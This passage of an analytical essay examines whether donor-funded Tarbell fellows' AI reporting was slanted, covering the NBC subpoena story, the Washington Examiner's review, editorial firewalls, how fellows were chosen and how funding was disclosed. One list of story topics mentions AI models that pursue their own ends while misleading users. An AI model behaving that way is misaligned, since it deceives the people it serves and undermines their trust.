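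NBC's story also covered accusations that OpenAI was trying to silence FLI. This prompted OpenAI to complain privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the story's author and that FLI helped to fund Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI declined to discuss the complaint with Tani, who reported that the company objected to the story's funding, not its reporting. Neither Tani nor the Washington Examiner mentions anyone finding a factual error in the story.

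OpenAI was right that readers should have been told about the connection from the start. FLI's $150,000 was for Tarbell Grants and probably paid none of the fellow's stipend, but few readers would accept that as a reason not to disclose it. Still, a missing disclosure doesn't make a story wrong, and the subpoenas were newsworthy regardless of who paid the reporter. Puck and The Decoder, neither of which is a known Tarbell host, also covered them.

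Tani disclosed in the article that Semafor had its own connection to Tarbell, through a placement it had cut short. Naina Bajekal, a spokesperson for Coefficient Giving, was previously executive editor of TIME, which has hosted four fellows by Tani's count. A leading thinker on media ethics declined to comment to Tani on the arrangement because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### The Washington Examiner's review

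Around the time Tani began asking questions, the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published a review of the 2025 cohort's articles. The Examiner found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, and concluded that donors were paying for reporters who amplified the donors' own concerns.

The Examiner doesn't say how many articles it read, how it chose them or how many dealt with each topic. It also doesn't compare them with what other AI reporters were writing. Safety and regulation could easily have been among the most frequent topics for any AI reporter in autumn 2025, so the finding means little without that comparison. The review covered at most three months of the placements and came too early to include any of the 15 stories by Ostrovsky that TIME lists.

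The Examiner's examples only partly support its conclusion. It mentions stories on chatbots and self-harm, data security, deepfakes and misinformation, cheating, bigotry in AI models, damage to the historical record, the energy use of data centres, and models that pursue their own ends while misleading users. Only the last is close to the fear of human extinction that the Examiner attributes to effective altruists. People with no interest in extinction often complain about cheating and energy use. Donors who want tighter regulation might welcome any bad publicity for AI, but by that standard almost any critical story would be evidence of influence.

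The Washington Examiner acknowledged a few positive stories, including the one in the South China Morning Post about research efficiency, but discounted them because the same reporters often wrote negative pieces. An independent reporter would be expected to write both. The Examiner also pointed out that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives editors a commercial reason to run these stories no matter who pays for them.

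It used similar reasoning about The Argument, an outlet that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 and later published pieces critical of AI companies. The money may have changed what The Argument published, or Open Philanthropy may have chosen an outlet whose writers already held those views.

A sound test would start with a complete list of the fellows' articles. Ostrovsky wrote 15 stories in about six months. At that rate, a fellow would write 22 or 23 over a full placement, and 16 fellows would write about 360. Researchers could match each article with AI stories that other reporters wrote for the same outlet in the same weeks, and remove the bylines. Raters who didn't know which stories came from fellows would then score them for topic, tone, the sources quoted and how well the evidence supported the claims. The sources matter because a fellow could write a neutral-sounding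 story while relying mainly on experts funded by Tarbell's donors.

Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the money caused it, because the fellows might have written the same stories without Tarbell. Researchers could check this by comparing fellows with applicants who reached the newsroom interviews but narrowly missed a place. They could also compare fellows' work before and after they joined. That would be possible for Hart, who had been a reporter at Forbes, but probably not for Williams, who came from mathematics and programming. With 16 fellows, either comparison would detect only large effects. Nobody seems to have tried anything like this.

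### Did anyone tell the fellows what to write?

Funders could have influenced the coverage by directing stories, by choosing reporters who already shared their views, or by paying for more reporters to cover AI. There is no public evidence that funders directed stories.

Crosson told Tani that there was a strict firewall and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Bajekal said Coefficient Giving was not involved in coverage decisions. People at three of the hosts also said, though not on the record, that their own editors were in charge. Even the Washington Examiner accepted that fellows' stories went through the same fact-checking as everything else their hosts published.

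Most of these people have a reputation to protect, and outsiders can't easily check whether a firewall is working. But if Tarbell had been directing stories, editors at many competing newsrooms would have had to go along with it or fail to notice. Semafor had good reason to report any interference it saw during its short placement, but Tani wrote that the fellows had complete editorial independence. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy".

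The firewall doesn't remove every incentive to please funders. Tarbell can pay for a second year, and a fellow who wants one might avoid annoying Tarbell or its donors without being asked to. There are no reported cases of this. An obvious place to look is coverage of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, because Tani describes Open Philanthropy as having ties to Anthropic. Tani says fellows have written stories critical of both companies but doesn't name any of the stories, so it is hard to tell whether fellows treated the two companies alike.

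### Choosing the reporters

There is better evidence that Tarbell influenced coverage through its choice of fellows, and most of it comes from Tarbell's own writing. Besides describing its ideal applicants as concerned about AI risk, Tarbell argued in its 2025 call that people who wanted to reduce those risks were neglecting journalism as a career. It also said there that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals & safety standards", a description more likely to come from an advocacy group than from an editor.

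The call is hard to reconcile with the statement on Tarbell's website, which the Washington Examiner quoted in late 2025, that it doesn't judge applicants on ideological alignment. Concern about AI risk is a position on one of the main questions the fellows would cover, even though it isn't an ideology and many people who have never heard of effective altruism share it. A good reporter who thought the risks were overblown could reasonably have decided not to apply after reading the call.

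Tarbell posted the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers are unusually likely to worry about AI, so it may have been tailoring its pitch to them rather than setting out a criterion. It also didn't say that applicants had to match the ideal. The application included questions about motivation, but Tarbell hasn't said how it scored the answers. The Examiner quoted the website months after Tarbell had picked the cohort, so the statement may describe a later policy.

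Tarbell made a similar case to donors in September 2025. In its fundraiser, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, it said it wanted every major newsroom to have a team of reporters who deeply understood AI's large-scale risks, and wanted AI covered at least as urgently as climate change. It also hoped for investigations into corporate lobbying, such as the industry's influence over SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill.

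A month later, the NBC fellow was reporting on OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, a story very close to what Tarbell had told donors it wanted. Tarbell could have influenced this coverage without suggesting the story, by helping to choose a reporter who would see that the subpoenas were newsworthy. But most good AI reporters would have seen that.

Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter on learning and technology, argued that the firewall comes too late because Tarbell has already used its influence by selecting the fellows. Any funder that picks reporters has this influence, but Tarbell shared the choice with newsrooms, which also interviewed candidates. Its choices also didn't lead to uniform coverage. Understanding AI expected even Williams, who has a background in AI safety research, to write more about education than existential risk, and Hobbhahn found Tarbell's reporters critical in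 interviews.

The ten-week course may also have influenced the coverage. Crosson's firewall covers what fellows write, but Tarbell had already taught them about AI and introduced them to speakers before they reached a newsroom. A course like that can affect which risks a reporter takes seriously and which experts they call first.

Tarbell's public wording has since become more neutral. Roush wrote that the 2026 fellowship was for journalists "interested in covering artificial intelligence", and the Tarbell Center introduces the 2027–28 round in almost the same words. Tarbell may have changed what it looks for, or it may have been writing for a wider audience than the forum's.

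### More reporters on AI

The Examiner's strongest point is that a Tarbell-funded reporter arrived at NBC News about a month before the network announced layoffs, reportedly for budget reasons.

The Washington Examiner offers no evidence that the fellow replaced anyone. Tarbell scheduled newsroom interviews for April, so NBC may well have agreed to take the fellow long before the layoffs. But the argument doesn't depend on anyone losing a job to a fellow. If donors pay for AI reporters and nobody pays for extra reporters on courts or local government, readers will get more AI coverage than newsrooms would have chosen to fund.

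The effect could be quite large for such a small programme. If the "few dozen" full-time AI reporters Tarbell refers to number between 36 and 60, another 16 would increase the total by 27% to 44%, though Tarbell may have already included its fellows in that figure.

The evidence is strongest for this kind of influence, partly because Tarbell openly aims for it. People disagree about whether it's bad. Critics told Tani that newsrooms were favouring a particular ideology by accepting the free labour. Crosson replied that AI companies are becoming some of the most powerful organisations on the planet, and that investigating them is exactly what journalists should do. Bajekal said that Coefficient Giving sees enormous potential for AI to speed up science and economic growth, as well as unprecedented risks, and called this "a common-sense view".

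Whether an extra AI reporter covers the benefits of AI as much as the dangers depends on who gets the job. Tarbell looked for people worried about risk, so the additional coverage probably leans somewhat toward the dangers, even if every story is accurate and every editor is independent.

Tani thought that editors might want to hesitate before taking journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view, at a time of record low trust in the media. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, is more relaxed about donors in general. Tofel (2026) argues in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that a newsroom that vets donors for their politics raises doubts about whether it can fairly cover those it rejects, and appears to endorse those it accepts.

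Tofel was writing about OpenAI, which also funds newsroom fellowships, though for AI engineering rather than reporting. It recently committed another $10 million to them, half of it in product credits (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Tofel's argument works better for a grant to a newsroom than for the Tarbell Fellowship, where the organisation providing the money also helps to pick the reporter. Tarbell is now starting to make grants too, and has pledged $10 million by the end of 2027 for newsrooms and other AI reporting projects (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*).

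### What readers were told

Host newsrooms disclosed the funding inconsistently. NBC put a note on the story, but only after OpenAI complained. TIME and The Verge mentioned Tarbell on some reporters' author pages. A reader could learn from these disclosures that Tarbell had supported the reporters, but would have to look elsewhere to learn who funds Tarbell and whether that funder has any connection to the story.

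In August 2026, Fox News reported that TIME and The Verge weren't disclosing that a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor was funding their AI reporters (Briceno, 2026, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*). The standard 2025 placements had ended by then and the next cohort was still in training, so the complaint must have concerned either older work or fellows who had stayed on. The complaint would be unfair to TIME if it meant that the magazine never mentioned Tarbell, but the connection to Anthropic is important for some stories. For example, Ostrovsky wrote in January about the constitution Anthropic had published for Claude, and a reader of that story would want to know if an Anthropic investor had helped pay for the reporter.

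Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, has a clearer rule. It promises a disclosure whenever it reports on one of its funders or interviews someone who works for one. Under that rule, the NBC story would have carried a note about FLI from the day it came out. The rule doesn't apply to host newsrooms, though, and Tarbell seems to have let each one decide what to tell readers.

Even Transformer's rule would miss some connections. FLI has received money from Open Philanthropy, so a fellow who quotes someone at FLI is quoting a group that shares a donor with Tarbell. The same goes for any other organisation that Coefficient Giving supports. Hobbhahn, who recommended a donation to Tarbell after its reporters had interviewed him, is a less obvious case. Newsrooms could have dealt with most of this by adding a line to every fellow's story saying that Tarbell paid the reporter and linking to Tarbell's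 list of donors.
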